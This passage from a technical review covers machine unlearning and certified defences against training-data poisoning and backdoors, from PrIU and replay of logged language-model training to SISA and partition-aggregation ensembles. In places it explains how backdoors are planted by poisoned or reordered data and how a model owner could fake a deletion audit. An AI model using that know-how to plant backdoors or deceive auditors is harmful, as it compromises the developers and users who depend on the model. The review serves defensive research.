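This has the same form as linear regression, so tokens and stored sums work as before.

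The intervals are so short that this hardly affects the original training run. Deletion causes a larger error, because PrIU picked each a and b while the deleted examples were still in the training data. Without those examples, the parameters would have been different and z might have fallen on another line, so the deleted examples keep some influence through the lines they helped to select. Suppose a remaining example had z = 2 in the original run but would have z = 0 after retraining. The line at z = 2 has a slope of about −0.105, and extending it to 0 gives 0.33, whereas f(0) is 0.5.

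Theorem 5 limits the damage. If Δn of n examples disappear and the longest interval has length Δx, the expected difference between PrIU's parameters and the retrained ones is at most

O((Δn/n) Δx) + O((Δn/n)²) + O((Δx)²)

Here Δx is 0.00004, so the middle term usually dominates, and deleting twice as many examples roughly quadruples the bound. If the model isn't updated at all, Wu and colleagues bound the error by a term of order Δn/n. Deleting 1% of the data gives an error of at most order 0.0001 with PrIU and 0.01 without it, ignoring constants that depend on the data and the penalty λ.

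This is weaker than certified deletion, but the difference probably matters less for backdoors than for privacy, since a model with nearly the same parameters as the retrained model should respond to the trigger in nearly the same way.

### Speed, accuracy and memory

To test PrIU, Wu and colleagues corrupted between 0.01% and 20% of the training examples by rescaling them, trained a model on the result, and then deleted exactly those examples. They used no backdoor trigger and already knew which examples were corrupted, so the experiments measure removal with perfect recall and precision.

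For deletion rates below 1%, PrIU-opt was up to two orders of magnitude faster than retraining for linear regression and up to about 23 times faster for logistic regression. The gains varied a lot between datasets:

| Logistic regression on | Speed-up at low deletion rates | Memory relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cov (54 features), batches of 10,000, 500 steps | about 23× | 4× |
| Cov, batches of 10,000, 3,000 steps | about 23× | 13× |
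| Cov, batches of 200, 10,000 steps | about 6× | 6× |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 features) | about 2.6× | 34× |
| RCV1 (47,236 features, mostly zeros) | about 1.1× | 1.1× |

The speed-ups exclude the time spent recording provenance during the original training run. PrIU may therefore save little time for a single deletion from a small model, but many deletions can reuse the same recording. In a test with ten deletions from a dataset of about 40 million examples, PrIU-opt was about ten times faster than retraining each time. This could also speed up a search for poisoned examples by making each trial deletion faster, although the searcher still has to choose which groups of examples to try.

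On every dataset, PrIU was as accurate as retraining, even with 20% of the examples deleted. Wu and colleagues also tried an influence function, which skips the training steps. It was up to ten times faster than PrIU-opt but much less accurate. On Heartbeat, a dataset of heart recordings, it reached 74.34% accuracy, while retraining and PrIU-opt both reached 82.78%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to influence functions because the researchers had to extend a method meant for single examples to large groups.

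Equal accuracy is fairly weak evidence that two models are the same. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with two classes, PrIU-opt and retraining both scored 52.99%, little better than guessing. It is more informative to compare the models' parameters using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two parameter vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After a 20% deletion, PrIU-opt's similarity to the retrained model was between 0.979 and 1 on the classification datasets, while the influence method's was between −0.04 and 0.74.

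Memory is the bigger obstacle. The CIFAR-10 model in these experiments is a logistic regression on pixels with about 30,000 parameters, which is very small compared with most neural networks. Even at that size, PrIU needed 34 times as much memory as retraining to run 2.6 times faster.

### Written networks

PrIU follows gradient descent step by step, but for some models a formula gives the final parameters directly. In the two-example case, gradient descent approaches the average label of the remaining examples, (p + 3q)/(p + q). The numerator and denominator are both sums over the data, so deleting an example only requires subtracting one term from each.

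The image classifiers of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which they call written networks, work in this way. Each image first passes through 544 hand-designed filters for edges and colours, which the method condenses into a vector φ of 1,024 numbers. The weights that turn these features into class scores are

W = (G + λI)⁻¹ B, where G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ

These are essentially the sums that PrIU stores for each batch, but taken over all labelled images at once. Earlier researchers knew how to delete data from such sums.

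The method also makes discrete choices, which complicates deletion. It selects the penalty λ from a list by testing each candidate on validation images. Then it labels a pool of unlabelled images with its own predictions, refits the weights with those images included, and repeats this for several rounds. Deleting a single image could change the choice of λ or a predicted label, and a changed label affects all later rounds. Rerunning everything would be exact but slow.

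Their theorem shows which choices need checking. Suppose a deletion changes the weights by Δ, and let ‖Δ‖ be the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector. The gap between two class scores of an image can then change by at most √2 ‖Δ‖ times the length of its feature vector, so the prediction can't change if the leading class is ahead by more than that. Going through the rounds in order and rechecking only the remaining cases returns exactly the model that a complete rerun would produce. The theorem requires features fixed before anyone looked at the data, a fixed tie-breaking rule, and exact arithmetic.

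The 2,400 matching requests show that rounding had little effect in practice. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,000 labelled and 44,000 unlabelled images, each of 240 deletion requests gave, in all three rounds, the same λ and predicted labels as a rerun, and the weights agreed to within 6 × 10⁻¹².

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 49% because the method learned none of its features from data. It fell to 45.5% after the classifier labelled its own data. Accuracy rose to 98% with features from DINOv2, a network that others had already trained on a large image collection, but the guarantee then covers only the data used on top of DINOv2. If an attacker had poisoned DINOv2's training images, deletion requests could not remove their influence.

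### Why deep networks are different

A deep network learns its features and its final weights together, and PrIU's method fails on even a very small one. A network that multiplies its input x by a parameter u and then by a parameter v outputs vux. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient with respect to u is vx(vux − y), which contains a product of three parameters. Each step can therefore roughly triple the highest power of the tokens, whereas in linear regression each step raises it by a fixed amount. PrIU's stored sums don't help either, because they rely on the data entering each step as a fixed matrix that multiplies the parameters.

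Practical networks also apply a nonlinear function in every layer. Straight lines could approximate these functions too, but they would again come from the original run, with one line for each unit, example and step. An error in one layer would also change the inputs to the next.

*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020), a follow-up that shares two authors with PrIU, does not use provenance tokens. It stores the parameters and the full gradient at every training step. After a deletion, it estimates the new gradient from the stored one and an approximation of the loss's curvature, then subtracts the gradients of the deleted examples. Every few steps it computes the gradient exactly to correct the accumulated error. The method works for any model trained by gradient descent, but the proof that the error stays small relative to the fraction of data deleted requires a strongly convex loss,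 which neural networks don't generally have. On a two-layer network for handwritten digits, DeltaGrad had to compute exact gradients throughout the first quarter of training and at least every second step after that, and it was only about 1.4 times faster than retraining.

Even if a computer could store the complete expression for a deep network, checking which tokens occur in it would not identify the poisoned examples. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that each training update reflects all the updates before it. After one pass through the data, nearly every parameter therefore depends on nearly every example. The only exceptions occur where the relevant gradients are exactly zero.

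The lineage of Dana's entry excluded Omar's row, but training rarely leaves any row out, so a list of everything a backdoor depends on includes nearly every training image. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, that list has a recall of 100% and a precision of about 1%.

Deleting an example can also leave the parameter unchanged even though the example's token occurs in the expression. If the labels in the two-example case were 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3, the parameter after two steps would be 0.75p + 1.5q − 0.75pq, and deleting the first example would leave the parameter at 1.5. This can't happen in the provenance polynomial of a database query, because its terms never cancel.

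A large change in the parameters is not a sign of poison either. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on the same batches in the same order, but slightly altered the weights of one copy. When they changed as little as a single weight early in training, the two copies ended up at different solutions, with a region of higher loss on the straight line between them. The same change later in training had no such effect, and pretrained networks were far more stable. The experiment altered weights, not data, but deleting an example also alters the weights from the first step that used it. Deleting a harmless photograph could therefore move a network's parameters a long way without changing its response to the trigger.

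## Replaying a recorded training run without the deleted examples

A developer who kept the right records can rerun a deep network's training, leaving out only the deleted examples, even though nobody can write out the network's full expression. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) does this for language models. The idea comes from databases, which log every change so they can redo the changes after a crash. PrIU replays training using stored sums, whereas X's method recomputes every gradient from the remaining data. This takes far more computation, but it needs no approximation and works for deep networks.

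### What the log contains

The examples for one training step often don't fit into a GPU's memory together. The training program then splits them into microbatches, adds up the gradients of several microbatches, and updates the parameters once. X logs 32 bytes for each microbatch:

- a hash, or short fingerprint, of the examples' identifiers in their original order, which a separate protected file translates back into identifiers
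- the number of examples
- the random seed
- the learning rate, which is the step size η and usually changes during training
- the number of the training step
- whether the parameters change after this microbatch
- a checksum for detecting damaged records

The log is small because it contains no text or gradients. X estimates that the log for 800,000 microbatches takes up 25.6 megabytes, while a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters and optimizer state) takes up about 13 gigabytes for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The optimizer is AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them in every update. Restoring only the parameters would not be enough, because a deleted example could still affect the model through these averages.

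Recording the order of the training data also matters for security. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by controlling the order of clean training data. A record of the data's contents alone would not reveal this attack.

### Getting the same bits twice

Running the same training twice usually gives slightly different parameters, even with the same seed and the same data. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain that a GPU may split a long sum across thousands of parallel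 lanes and combine the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the hardware.

Common machine learning frameworks have a deterministic mode that fixes the order of operations on a given machine. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested this mode on a small network for handwritten digits. The error was exactly zero when they recomputed training steps on the same type of GPU, but on a different type the parameters differed by about 0.000001 after a single step. Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a tiny change early in training can lead to a different solution.

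X therefore fixes the GPU model, the software versions, the numerical format and how the work is divided, and switches off features that choose the fastest algorithm while the program runs. If any of these settings has changed, the replay does not start. X's first version also requires training for 100 steps twice and checking that the two results match byte for byte before anyone relies on the log.

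Determinism can slow training. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic version of attention, a central operation in language models, can process up to 37.9% less data per second. It also reports that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, so some developers may already accept the slowdown for other reasons.

X has demonstrated exact deletion only on a single GPU, but developers train large models on many machines. Replay itself is possible at a larger scale. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on a cluster and fixed the order of every sum, so that anyone can recompute any single step on different hardware and get the same bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) covers training runs whose course depends on timing because machines can fail or respond late. Its training system records these events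 on a tape, from which the developer can reproduce the run exactly.

### Choosing a checkpoint and filling the gaps

The replay has to start from a checkpoint saved before the model first trained on any deleted example. X's first version reports a test in which a tiny language model had already trained on some of the 45 examples to be deleted, out of 2,009, when the checkpoint was saved. After the replay, at least one parameter differed by 0.029 from its value in a model retrained without those 45 examples. In a second test with an early enough checkpoint, the two models matched bit for bit.

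Starting from the checkpoint, the program follows the log but replaces each deleted example with a fixed dummy text that has a weight of zero. The loss of a microbatch is a weighted sum over its examples, so the dummy text contributes nothing to the gradient. It also keeps the other examples in their original positions. Without it, later examples could receive different random numbers, and the smaller arrays might make the GPU add numbers in a different order.

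The dummies work because a language model normally processes each text in a batch separately. Many image classifiers instead use batch normalisation, which rescales each example using averages over the whole batch. A dummy image would change these averages and affect the other images in the batch, so the method would need adapting for such networks.

The loss also has to be a sum, not an average. In an average over four examples, each has a weight of 1/4, but after one is deleted, the other three would each have a weight of 1/3. The replay would then change how strongly the model learns from the remaining examples.

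If all the examples in a training step are deleted, the program skips the update. Without the skip, AdamW would still move the parameters, because its running averages contain earlier gradients and because it shrinks the parameters a little at every update. One could reasonably define deletion to include that movement, but X does not.

### Results on three language models

X tested the method on two open Pythia language models, with about 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Pythia models were trained further on Wikipedia text, and Llama was fine-tuned on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

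In each case X compared two runs. One was a reference run that followed the original order and gave the deleted examples no weight. The other was a replay from a checkpoint, using a copy of the data from which the deleted examples had been physically removed. The parameters and the optimizer state matched bit for bit in all of these tests:

| Model | Deleted examples | Parameters and optimizer state |
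|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | four different selections | identical |
| Pythia 2.8B | a random 5% | identical |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of the 4,000 TOFU examples | identical |

The replay achieves exact deletion in the strictest sense, for networks far larger than the models PrIU can handle. None of the deleted examples was poisoned, but the guarantee doesn't depend on what they contain. If they had planted a backdoor, the attack success rate after the replay would equal that of the reference run, which could still be high if some poisoned examples had not been located.

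The TOFU experiment provides little evidence about forgetting, because the model's behaviour hardly changed. The average probability of the correct answers to the deleted questions was 0.168 before the deletion and 0.167 after it, probably because the model hadn't learned much from the data. On the questions that stayed in the training set, the average was only 0.165, compared with 0.880 for a reference model that other researchers had trained. X draws no conclusion about forgetting from these measurements, partly because nobody had measured the model before fine-tuning.

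The guarantee also covers only logged training. All three models had finished their original pretraining before X's log began. If an attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, replaying the later training could not remove that influence, and there is no way to create the missing log afterwards.

### More than one model trained without the same examples

"The model trained without these examples" can mean more than one model, depending on how the replay handles the gaps they leave in the batches. Suppose the one-parameter model from the PrIU example, which starts at 0 and has a step size of 0.5, is trained on four examples with the labels 1, 9, 3 and 2, in batches of two. Someone then deletes the example with label 9.

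| Procedure | First batch | Second batch | Parameter after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gap | 1 | 3, 2 | 0.5, then 2.5 |
| Repack in the same order | 1, 3 | 2 | 2, then 2 |
| Shuffle and repack | 3, 2 | 1 | 2.5, then 1.75 |

All three procedures train on the same remaining data. They give different models because each gradient depends on the current parameter, and repacking changes which examples the model has seen before each step. Repacking the remaining data also gave different parameters from the replay in X's experiments. A repacked run can also have fewer steps, which shifts the learning rate schedule.

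Replays with gaps have batches of varying size, while repacked runs have full batches except perhaps at the end. The two procedures can therefore produce different distributions of models, so averaging over many seeds would not resolve the ambiguity, and the definition of exact deletion has to refer to a stated retraining procedure. X keeps everything in the original run fixed except the deleted examples, and calls this trace-preserving deletion. X argues only that a claim of exactness needs some such choice, not that this one is always best.

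The problem is bigger when training has several stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that language models trained on the same stages in a different order end up with different internal states and behaviour, and that the usual definition of equivalence to retraining ignores this. Its impossibility result covers methods that use only the finished model and the data to be forgotten, so it doesn't apply to methods, such as X's, that prepare for deletion during training.

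The choice of procedure probably matters little for removing a backdoor, because none of the three procedures trains on a poisoned example if the located set contains all the poison. The choice matters more to someone who wants to check that a deletion was exact, or to measure the small effect of a single example.

### The cost of scattered deletions

The replay can skip only the part of training before the first deleted example. If the deleted examples are scattered at random, that part is usually very short.

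Suppose 400 of 4,000 examples are deleted and training passes through the data once. The 400 deleted positions split the 3,600 remaining examples into 401 groups: one before the first deletion, one after the last, and 399 in between. Some groups may be empty, but by symmetry all have the same expected size, 3,600/401, or about 9. The first deleted example is therefore expected near position 10. In general, with m deletions among n positions, the expected first position is

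(n + 1)/(m + 1)

which here is 4,001/401 ≈ 9.98. Even if there is a checkpoint immediately before the first deleted example, almost the whole run has to be replayed:

| Deleted examples out of 4,000 | Expected position of the first | Share of the run to replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,000 | 50% |
| 9 | about 400 | 90% |
| 39 | about 100 | 97.5% |
| 400 | about 10 | 99.8% |

Training for several passes over the data increases the share that must be replayed, because every example already occurs in the first pass. With five passes, deleting one random example requires replaying 90% of the training on average.

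Real checkpoints are also further apart than the table assumes. In the Pythia 160M run, each update used 16 text sequences and X saved a checkpoint every 250 updates, so checkpoints were 4,000 sequences apart. More frequent checkpoints would use more storage and would hardly help with scattered deletions.

Replay can therefore take about as much computation as retraining, because the computer still has to process the dummies. It saves a lot of computation only when the poisoned examples first appear late in training. If they all came from a supplier whose data the developer used only in the last tenth of training, the developer needs to replay only that tenth. X's first version also proposes storing the parameter change from each of the most recent steps, so that the developer can undo those steps directly. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this would take about 2.6 gigabytes per step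 before compression. Methods such as SISA reduce the computation needed for scattered deletions by limiting how much of the model each example can affect, but the developer has to train a different kind of model from the start.

### Testing a suspected group

Replay can also help locate the poison. If a defender suspects the 400 examples that came from one supplier, they can replay the training without them and measure the new model's attack success rate. The order, seeds and learning rates are unchanged, so any difference between the original model and the new one comes from leaving out those examples.

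The test gives the exact effect of removing the group from this run, but the defender still has to interpret it. If the rate falls from 90% to 2%, the group very likely contained enough poison to sustain the backdoor, although many of its examples may be harmless. A fall from 90% to 87% would be much weaker evidence, because removing harmless data can also change the rate a little. The defender could estimate this effect by replaying the training without a random group of the same size.

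If the backdoor survives, the group isn't necessarily clean, since its poison may be redundant.

The bigger problem is choosing which groups to test. A replay of the Llama run took about 1,715 seconds, or 29 minutes. Testing all 4,000 examples one at a time would therefore take 79 days on one GPU, and could still miss redundant poison. Testing all of the roughly 8 million pairs would take 435 years. There are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible groups, or roughly 10¹²⁰⁴, so no amount of hardware could test them all. The defender needs other evidence to narrow down the suspect examples, and can then use replay to check them.

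### Why the parameters can't replace the log

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that, without a log, it is impossible in general to tell from the finished model whether training used a certain example, because different datasets can lead to the same parameters.

The one-parameter model shows how. A batch with the labels 1 and 3 has the gradient

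(w − 1) + (w − 3) = 2w − 4

and a batch with two examples labelled 2 has the gradient

(w − 2) + (w − 2) = 2w − 4

The two batches have equal gradients for every value of w, so training on either one gives the same parameter at every step. Neither the final model nor a complete set of checkpoints could show whether training used the example labelled 3.

In neural networks, such matches are usually only approximate. Thudi and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, two different datasets can produce arbitrarily close updates if the batches are large enough. They also found close matches in experiments on handwritten digits. An owner could therefore leave a model unchanged and claim to have deleted an example from its training data. The claim would pass any test that checks only whether some training run without the example could have produced the model's parameters.

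Thudi and colleagues conclude that deletion is well defined only as a property of the procedure. An auditor has to check what the owner ran, because no property of the resulting parameters can prove deletion. Even with certified deletion, the auditor has to verify that the owner used the certified procedure. The same argument applies to attribution: if two datasets could have produced the same model, attributing its behaviour to a particular example requires knowing how it was trained.

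Later work suggests that such substitutions are easier to detect than this implies, at least when the auditor has the checkpoints. Suliman and colleagues tested the existing methods for replacing training data in a log. When every example in a batch was replaced, the error was at least 100 times larger than ordinary rounding differences, and at least 10,000 times larger in the more precise number formats. Replacing a single example in a large batch was sometimes much harder to detect. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other data could have produced a recorded step, and these conditions held at every checkpoint sampled in its experiments.

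An auditor who can reproduce the arithmetic exactly doesn't need to tolerate any error, so approximate substitutes would fail the audit. Suliman and colleagues considered it unrealistic to always require exact reproduction, since the original hardware may not be available. Donaghy and colleagues' method gives the same results on different hardware, so models trained with it don't have this problem.

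Exact arithmetic doesn't make the log trustworthy, however. X notes that the checksums can reveal accidental damage, but not tampering by an operator who can replace both a file and its checksum. This may not matter to a company that trusts its own records and is cleaning up its own model. A customer who bought the model would need stronger evidence, such as a fingerprint of the log that the company deposited with a third party during training.

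## Training on separate partitions: SISA and Deep Partition Aggregation

In an ordinary deep network, nearly every parameter depends on nearly every training example. A developer can prevent this by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and letting the models vote on every answer. Each model's parameters then depend only on its own part of the data, however complicated the training was. This provenance is coarse because it doesn't distinguish between examples in the same part, but it is exact because deleting an example from one part changes nothing in the models trained on the other parts.

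SISA uses this structure to reduce the computation needed to delete examples that someone has already located. Deep Partition Aggregation uses it to guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change an answer, even if nobody finds them.

### SISA: retraining one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer randomly divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, sharing nothing between the models. Each shard is divided into slices. Training starts on the first slice and adds the others one at a time, keeping the earlier slices in the training data. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice. To delete an example in the third slice, the developer returns to the checkpoint from before that slice was added and repeats the rest of that shard's training without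 the example.

SISA's deletion is exact relative to retraining the whole ensemble with the same division into shards. The guarantee also requires a voting rule that doesn't depend on the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to decide which models to trust on which inputs, but a deletion might then require retraining the controller too, and the accuracy gains were too small to justify this.

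With S shards, a single deletion requires retraining on only 1/S of the data. Slices save less. With four equal slices, the four training stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computation. A deletion from the first slice means repeating all 10 units, and deletions from the second, third and fourth mean repeating 9, 7 and 4. The average is 7.5 units, or 75% of the total. With more slices this falls towards two thirds, so slicing makes a deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average.

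The savings shrink quickly when deletions are scattered. If K deleted examples fall into random shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

| Deleted examples | Expected share of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 500 | 100% |

This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the gains disappear once there are more than about three deletions per shard. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, SISA was 4.63 times faster than retraining for 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a dataset of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions. Top-five accuracy, the share of images with the correct label among the model's top five guesses, fell by 19 points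 because each model had seen too few images of each class. The loss was much smaller when the models started from a pretrained network. With ten shards on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, top-five accuracy then fell by less than one point.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy requests, which concern a tiny fraction of the data, and explicitly left poisoning aside. An attack that scatters 500 poisoned images across the dataset would almost certainly reach all 20 shards, so SISA would save little time over retraining from scratch. But the developer can choose how to divide the data. Bourtoule and colleagues propose grouping examples that people are likely to want deleted into the same shards, and a developer could do the same with data from less trusted suppliers. If one of those suppliers turns out to be an attacker, only the shard containing its data needs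 retraining.

Shards can also help locate the poisoned data. If the trigger changes the answer of only one of the 20 models, that model's shard is the most likely to contain poisoned examples. This is only a hint, because a trigger can also change a clean model's answer. Nor does it identify individual poisoned examples. If 500 of a shard's 2,500 images are poisoned, flagging the whole shard gives a precision of 20%.

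### How many poisoned examples a vote can tolerate

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same structure to obtain a guarantee that doesn't require locating the poisoned examples. The method assigns each training example to one of k partitions using a hash function, which turns the example into a number. For images, the method adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k.

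Each example's partition must depend only on the example itself. If the developer instead assigned examples to partitions in rotation, an attacker who inserted one image at the start would shift every later image into the next partition and could change all k models. With a hash function, inserting or deleting an example changes only one partition. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each partition and fix the random seed.

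Now suppose that an attacker inserts or deletes r examples. At most r partitions change, so at most r models change their votes. In the worst case, all of them switch from the leading answer to the runner-up. If the leader had n₁ votes and the runner-up had n₂, they now have n₁ − r and n₂ + r, and the leader still wins if

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, or equivalently r < (n₁ − n₂)/2

If the tie rule favours the leader, r can also equal (n₁ − n₂)/2.

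Take 250 models looking at a road sign. 140 vote for "stop", 90 for "speed limit" and 20 for other signs.

| Insertions or deletions | Worst case for "stop" | Worst case for "speed limit" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 90 | stop |
| 24 | 116 | 114 | stop |
| 25 | 115 | 115 | depends on the tie rule |
| 26 | 114 | 116 | speed limit |

The answer therefore tolerates 25 changes if ties go to "stop" and 24 otherwise. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, since it removes the original and inserts a new version, possibly in a different partition, so the ensemble tolerates only 12 altered images under either tie rule.

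The defender can calculate this certificate from poisoned data. If the votes above come from a poisoned dataset, every dataset within 24 changes of it gives the same answer, including the original clean dataset if the attacker made no more than 24 changes. In database terms, the certificate is a lower bound on the smallest number of changes to the input that would alter this output.

The same argument applies to suppliers. If the developer assigns all of a supplier's examples to one partition, that supplier can change only one vote, however many examples it poisons. This works only if an attacker can't pose as many suppliers.

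### What the certificate means for a triggered input

Suppose the road sign has a yellow square on it and the attacker inserted at most 24 images. The certificate then guarantees that the ensemble gives the marked sign the same label as an ensemble trained without the poison would. Some of the 250 models may well have learned the backdoor, but too few to change the result.

This doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because a trigger can also mislead a clean model, as the yellow square sometimes did in Gu and colleagues' experiment. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that partitioning protects against backdoors provided that the trigger alone doesn't fool a model trained on clean data.

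A bigger practical problem is that the defender has to assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples. A certificate for 24 images guarantees nothing if the attacker inserted 500, and the defender can't tell from the votes whether the attacker exceeded the limit.

### Certified sizes on images

Levine and Feizi measured the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images had a correct and certified answer. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a set of German traffic signs.

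| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of partitions, so large certificates need many partitions. But more partitions mean fewer examples for each model, and weaker models disagree more. Models can learn digits from 20 or 50 examples, but the CIFAR-10 models were so weak that going from 50 partitions to 250 made the certificate smaller. With 1,000 partitions, fewer than half the answers were correct even without an attack. Nine insertions is also far fewer than the 500 images in a typical 1% attack.

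*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained larger certificates by training models on overlapping subsets of the data, so that each example is used in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partitioning is already optimal up to a constant factor, as long as each model learns as efficiently as possible. Tolerating substantially more poison would then require models that learn from fewer examples, rather than a better voting scheme.

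Analyzing an ensemble's individual models can give a stronger guarantee. The standard certificate assumes that a single bad example can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and changing any model's vote takes at least 40 wrong labels. An attacker has to change at least three votes to force a tie, which takes at least 120 wrong labels, whereas the standard certificate tolerates at most three. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many wrong labels each model can withstand, then combine these results to find the fewest an attacker needs to change the ensemble's prediction. This second step takes polynomial time, whereas finding the smallest deletion that changes a database query's result can be NP-hard.

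With this method, splitting CIFAR-10 into ten partitions gave a median certified tolerance of 219 wrong labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 partitions, so splitting the data very finely may be unnecessary. These certificates cover only attackers who change labels and leave the images alone, so they don't apply to someone who pastes yellow squares onto stop signs. The calculation is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and approximate for real ones.

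### Including the trigger in the certificate

Two papers from 2026 add random noise to the input before the models vote, which removes the need to assume that the trigger alone is harmless. If the noise is large compared with the trigger, the noisy versions of an image with and without the trigger look much the same.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines this with Deep Partition Aggregation. Pick one of N models at random and show it a noisy copy of the image. If R changes to the training data and a trigger occur together, the probability of any given answer changes by at most

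R/N + (1 − R/N) δ

where δ is the most that the trigger alone could change it. At worst, the attacker controls a share R/N of the models completely, and for the rest has to rely on the trigger getting through the noise. With 250 models, 25 changes and δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a small random sample of the data and add noise to the training images. For models that distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 7, they certified correct answers on over 45% of test images against a trigger combined with poison in 2% of the training images. An earlier method, which trained every model on the full dataset, certified almost no answers when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

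This is progress, but 45% is low for a task with two classes. A program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, however much the training data was poisoned. The certificate also covers only very faint triggers, and only poisoned images whose labels are unchanged. It allows each image to change by a Euclidean distance of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, whereas adding a white three-by-three square to a black background requires a distance of 3. The method also requires training 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

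### Language models and the cost of partitioning

Training hundreds of large models on separate partitions need not take much more total training than a single model, because each example still goes into only one model. But the developer has to store every model and run all of them for every answer, and each model learns from only a fraction of the data.

Recent work suggests that partitioning can work fairly well for fine-tuning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned a language model with about one billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on each part. Training all 500 adapters took less than two hours on one GPU. For the median request, an attacker would need to insert or delete at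 least 249 training examples to make the ensemble call a different tool. This is almost the maximum for 500 models, so the models must have agreed nearly unanimously. They could still agree on the wrong tool, and the ensemble chose the correct one 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

This result fits the lethal dose conjecture. A model already trained on a language needs few examples to learn a new task, so the developer can divide the data into many parts without making each adapter useless. X mentions two other systems that use the same idea for exact deletion, one by separating the data across small trainable components and the other by separating it across prompts.

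Running the ensemble takes the most compute. One GPU running the 500 models in turn took 150 seconds to produce an answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would cut this to 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware. Training adapters for only the last three layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster, but lowered the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

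Longer answers are harder to certify, because changing one word can change everything after it. The models can vote on each token (a word or part of a word) before any of them continues. They can also vote on whole phrases, but then the votes may be split among slightly different wordings. When Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on human preferences between answers, the standard certificate against nine changes to the training data covered less than one token on average.

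Partitioning may work better in practice than the certificates suggest. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject. In the worst case, the attack success rate was 48.9% for a single model and 5.7% for the ensemble of 20. The certificate doesn't cover this result, because so much poison would reach every partition. However, the experiment tested only one kind of attack, and an attacker who knew about the ensemble might do better.

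The objection still applies to pretraining. All 500 adapters share one pretrained model, so a backdoor from its original training data could influence every vote. Souly and colleagues' attack needed about 250 poisoned documents. To certify pretraining against that many, a developer would have to pretrain more than 500 separate models, each on less than 0.2% of the data. None of these papers proposes a way to avoid this.

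### Certified deletion by noise

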